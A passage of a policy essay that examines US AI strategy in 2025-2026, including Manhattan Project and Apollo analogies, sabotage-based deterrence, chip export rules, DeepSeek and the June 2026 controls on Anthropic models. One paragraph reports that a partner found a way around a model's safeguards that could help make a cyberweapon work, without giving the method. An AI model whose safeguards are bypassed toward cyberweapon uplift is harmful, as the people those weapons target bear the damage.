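Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, wanted a national AGI programme but disliked the commission's choice of the Manhattan Project as a precedent. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they point out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build a single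 weapon, while Apollo was a public, civilian-run programme that left behind technologies with many uses.

They think AGI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon", so the country that uses it best will gain more than the one that invents it. Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers. It would also pay for research that companies neglect, build national stores of data, expand the electricity supply and fund work on safety and security. They warn that secrecy would erode public trust. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its adoption slowed because the public associated it with bombs. They also doubt that the United States would win a construction race, since China is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast.

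Kuiken had already rejected the contrast in his interview with Axios. He said that Apollo and the Manhattan Project "were all contracts with industry", and that an AGI project would be too. Companies did do much of the work on the bomb, and DuPont, for example, built the plutonium reactors at Hanford. But the government owned the plants and was the only customer. Kuiken's point also doesn't address the main disagreement, because Chessen and Martell object to secrecy and a narrow military purpose, and a government can use contracts for a secret military programme as well as for an open one with broader aims.

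Apollo is also a flawed precedent. Like the Manhattan Project, it was a race against a rival, and its single spectacular goal makes it an odd model for spreading technology through small businesses. Chessen and Martell acknowledge that models will need protection from theft, but openness makes this harder. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of Chinese espionage will think their programme gives away too much.

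### Could a government control AI as it controlled the bomb?

The state has run an unusually large share of the nuclear weapons supply chain. The US government owned the enrichment plants, reactors and weapons laboratories, and until 1954 American law kept nearly all nuclear technology under government control. AI, by contrast, depends on private cloud companies, foreign chip factories and researchers who can change jobs. A government that wanted the same control over AI would have to take over a large, working industry rather than create a new one.

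Aschenbrenner partly concedes this. He notes that companies can help make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one, and he calls his own plan "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. A defender of the plan could reply that the state doesn't need the whole supply chain if it controls a chokepoint such as the model weights, which are the finished product and fit on storage that guards can watch. But controlling one set of weights doesn't stop a rival from training another, and theft is easy to miss because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

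### Would rivals attack it?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, rejected the idea of an American Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that China would sabotage such a project before the United States could acquire permanent military superiority or lose control of a superintelligence that threatened everyone. China would start with cyberattacks on the training runs and, if those failed, strike the data centres. Their own proposal drew on nuclear deterrence, with this threat of sabotage as the basis for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and on nuclear nonproliferation, with tight security for chips and weights.

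Aschenbrenner had foreseen such attacks and wrote that the government would have to protect data centres from sabotage. He treated this as one more job for the project, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the vulnerability would last and could keep the peace. Their objection also applies to private companies. If China would bomb a government data centre to prevent an American superintelligence, it has the same motive to bomb a company's. A declared national race would, however, make America's intention more obvious and the target easier to choose.

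### What the commission recommended next

A year later, the commission's public recommendations do not include the AGI programme. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress to require tracking technology in advanced chips, and to let China rent some chips through the cloud instead of buying them. It now proposes a different national goal, "Quantum First" by 2030, which calls for quantum computers that outperform ordinary ones in code-breaking, drug discovery and materials science. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with this proposal. To justify this goal, the commission "presumes" that China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes and is probably hiding its best work, much as Kuiken had told his colleagues to assume about AI.

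The commission may not have dropped AGI. The text of Recommendation 8, which concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", is in a classified annex and could contain a version of the AGI programme or something unrelated.

The public evidence from 2026 gives even less sign of a crash programme. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations. One is to conduct security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, when Americans use them for sensitive purposes. Another would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United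 States needed. The summary mentions no AGI programme, though it does not cover every recommendation.

The commission also sounded less worried that China was about to surge ahead in computing. According to Stan (2026), in *US report*, it found that China's military was trying to obtain Nvidia's best chips but that the country still had far less computing power than the United States, largely because of export controls. The commission was more worried about data, which it believed China was turning into a national asset that could put the country ahead in AI, according to Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*.

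That August, Kuiken, by then the commission's vice chair, told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to a Chinese account, 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026). Since he had proposed the AGI project himself, this is good evidence that his priorities changed, but weaker evidence that he no longer wants AGI. His new priority resembles the national data infrastructure that Chessen and Martell had included in their Apollo programme.

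### The Genesis Mission and the government's growing role

Trump's officials did not adopt the commission's programme, but they kept the comparison to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2". His department grew out of the original project and still runs Los Alamos. That November, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

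The Genesis Mission is a programme to speed up science with AI. The order told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data, and to use them to train models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate experiments. Building AGI is not its stated purpose. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 research projects by July 2026. Chessen and Martell think a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost twenty times that amount each year. Also in July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

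Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up better than the commission's recommendation. He said the national security state would become involved, and it clearly has. He expected Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, and in June 2026 the government took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members.

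But the government has not taken over development. Switching off a company's product is regulation, which falls far short of merging the leading labs and moving their researchers to the desert. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in late September the White House had presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord, and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Aschenbrenner, whose deadline runs to 2028, predicted that companies would join "voluntarily", so the accord could be an early step towards his project, or equally a way to avoid it.

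Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI, so he now has a financial stake in how the AI boom turns out. Running the fund is consistent with still believing in the project, because he had always expected several years of enormous private profits before the government stepped in, and a role for private contractors afterwards.

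## 2025: DeepSeek, the data-centre buildout and the export of American AI

The commission's call for an AGI programme was two months old when Donald Trump returned to the White House. Over the next year his government treated AI mainly as an industry to expand at home and sell abroad. One popular explanation is that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shocked Washington into this policy in January 2025 by coming close to the best American models at a much lower cost. The dates do not fit well:

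- 13 January: President Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world.
- 14 January: Biden signed an order on building AI infrastructure.
- 20 January: Trump took office and revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. The same day DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and build products on, and which DeepSeek (2025) described as on par with OpenAI's o1.
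- 21 January: OpenAI announced Stargate, a company that would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.
- 23 January: Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- 27 January: shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, fell by about 17%.

Trump had revoked the safety order and OpenAI had announced Stargate before investors panicked over DeepSeek's R1. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign. Even V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, came out after the election, about a month before R1.

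Critics had also opposed the Diffusion Rule before the crash. Oracle, the software and cloud company, had called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). On 23 January, Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the rule would reduce demand for American chips and push other countries to build systems without them. The government had also supported data centres under Biden, whose infrastructure order stayed in force until Trump replaced it that July, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

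DeepSeek may still have influenced later decisions, such as the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule in May. It also gave both sides of the argument over chips a new example.

### How far the Diffusion Rule resembled nonproliferation

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. The roughly 150 countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could buy a limited amount.

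According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion. Because the limit was set in processing power, the number of chips allowed would fall as chips improved, to about 22,000 of Nvidia's next model and 13,000 of the one after. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington. A company that met strict security requirements and cut its ties to Chinese suppliers could install up to about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power at home and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

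The rule also put the weights of the most powerful models under export control, although no existing model reached the threshold.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, used the language of nonproliferation. Its rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes a strategy for "controlling the proliferation of advanced AI models", and the bureau's public guidance warned of "unchecked proliferation". Like the NPT, the rule offered access to a technology in return for safeguards. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes it as also dividing the world into AI "haves" and "have nots".

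But the NPT puts obligations on both sides, whereas the Diffusion Rule was a US regulation under which the United States promised no restraint of its own. The rule was also looser than the NPT about use. A customer in a middle-tier country could use the best American models over the internet, through an app or an API (a connection that lets one program use another). The closest nuclear equivalent would be selling a country electricity while keeping the reactor at home. Models with published weights were exempt, and the threshold for controlling other models would rise as the published ones improved.

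Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, call the nuclear regime an "export cartel", which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They think chip controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it. Another weakness, according to CSIS, was that the rule exempted published weights and so gave middle-tier countries a reason to favour open models, which DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released in the greatest numbers.

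### What DeepSeek showed about export controls

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Chinese engineers who could not buy enough chips were learning to use theirs more efficiently, while American companies lost sales. On this view, the United States should rely less on restricting exports and compete for customers.

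Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite conclusion the same day in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 about half as good as the leading American models on that scale. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier, so its low cost was roughly on trend. DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $6 million, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei considered better. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion.

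Amodei expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get those chips, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a time. He thought China could hide purchases worth $1 billion but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

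By Amodei's own figures, export controls could delay a rival by about 20 months. This assumes that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls fourfold a year, that both countries learn the same methods, and that the rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power. Whether the delay matters depends on what the leader does in the meantime. Amodei thought AI might help build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project.

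Amodei and Brookings also disagreed about why DeepSeek had become efficient. Amodei said the company was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors, so scarcity could not have been the main cause. If he was right, export controls had hardly constrained DeepSeek yet, so its success is weak evidence that they backfire or that they work. Companies on both sides of the debate had commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

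### From Vance's Paris speech to chip sales in China

On 11 February, at the Paris AI summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He presented the United States as the partner of choice for countries that wanted AI, and warned them against buying technology from authoritarian governments. He also promised to keep American chips from adversaries, so control remained part of the policy despite the emphasis on opportunity.

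On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security recounts, and it promised a replacement. But the previous month it had begun to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls on China. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* took this as a clear sign that strong export controls would continue.

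Trump toured the Gulf that week. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates announced plans to buy large numbers of American chips, and the Emirati plan included an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. Belfield had projected that the largest training run of 2030 would need that much power.

The Gulf states still needed American licences to buy chips after the rule's withdrawal, as they had since 2023. The rule would have replaced some of the bargaining over licences with fixed allowances. Without it, Trump could negotiate each sale, as Biden's officials had done on a smaller scale. After months of talks, the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed equipment made by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, in exchange for access to Nvidia's chips.

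The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three aims that any policy on AI exports has to balance: controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over other governments. Biden's rule combined all three. Trump's approach in the Gulf gave more weight to promotion and leverage.

On 23 July the administration published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order to promote the export of the "American AI technology stack". Under the order, the Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to offer packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, which the government would help them sell. Another order that day sped up permits for data centres.

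In December, Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which his officials had restricted in April.

### Sacks's case for exports

David Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, was the most prominent defender of this policy. He said diffusion "should be a good word", because American companies would win if most of the world built on their technology. Biden's officials might have agreed in part, since their rule also promised "responsible diffusion". They disagreed with Sacks about which buyers were safe and how many chips each should have.

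Sacks thought that people exaggerated the danger of smuggling. Advanced chips come in server racks that weigh about two tons, and an inspector can count them at a data centre. Amodei agreed that a million chips might be physically hard to smuggle. But a Chinese company can use chips abroad without moving them. CSIS reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Chinese companies had also bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. In these cases, an inspector who counted the racks might not learn who was using them.

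His other main argument was that buyers refused by the United States would turn to Huawei. In early 2025 that was unlikely to happen soon. Carnegie found no sign that Huawei had built a data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and CSIS put the company one or two generations behind Nvidia. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because customers who have built their software around one company's chips find it expensive to switch. It is weaker for sales to China, because as long as Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can make, American chips mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

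Critics also doubted that every buyer was a reliable partner. Carnegie warned that generous deals would move a strategic industry to Gulf states that offered subsidies and light regulation but did not share American interests. In the worst case, a host government could seize the data centres. Defenders of the deals can reply that the United States cannot connect new power stations quickly enough to meet demand. Carnegie accepted much of this but pointed to Australia, Canada and Norway as allies with spare power.

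The disagreement over China is about whether computing power or market share matters more. Amodei thought that access to chips would decide whether China matched the United States, and in January 2025 he wanted to ban even the H20. Sacks thought the greater danger was a world that ran on Chinese technology. There is good reason to withhold chips if AI will be smarter than people within a couple of years, and to sell them if adoption will be gradual and take decades.

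### Commerce as a form of rivalry

The administration described AI in commercial terms, but also as a contest between states. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a "race to achieve global dominance", which it compares to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) similarly promises hundreds of thousands of jobs and "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America".

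The administration's position differs considerably from "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI is unlikely to give one country lasting dominance. Both oppose nonproliferation, but the administration still treated AI as a race, a framing the paper rejects. Its export programme seems closer to Atoms for Peace, which also used American technology to keep other countries from depending on a rival. The sales to China fit this pattern least well, because Eisenhower did not try to stop the Soviet Union from developing its own reactors by offering it American ones.

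### The controls of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, which Sacks had opposed, arguing that it would help the largest companies capture their regulator, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

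Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The legal basis was uncertain because American law had not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change that. Biden's rule had deliberately not covered remote use, so in this respect Trump's officials went further than the rule they had dropped as too burdensome.

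It is less clear that officials had changed their minds about AI. Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, defended the order as a last resort. He said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access without White House permission. If the order was mainly a punishment, it is weak evidence of what kind of technology officials thought AI was.

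The treatment of OpenAI is better evidence, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. In August the administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing in the center's August article and in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner is a critic of the administration, but his description fits a system in which companies wait for approval that the law does not require.

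The controls also undermined the export policy. Customers abroad had lost access to two models within hours because of a dispute in Washington. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign buyers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." CSIS had warned in 2025 that middle-tier countries might respond to American controls by building a modest AI stack of their own. The June order gave them a new reason to do so after the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had removed one.

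In September 2026 the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons wrote that the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons appeared to have "won out" over other analogies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison has misdirected policy but finds it useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that others may use to harm millions. By then the government had taken some control over model releases from the companies, and Conner had the same worry about power concentrated in the president.

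Gibbons's evidence that the analogy won is mainly examples of how people talk. Two of the clearest, the USCC's proposal and Energy Secretary Wright's "Manhattan Project 2", predate the Gulf deals and the export order, so officials could use nuclear language while promoting exports. The June order is stronger evidence that the government had come to treat some models as weapons, although Sacks compared Fable's abilities to a cyberweapon rather than a bomb.
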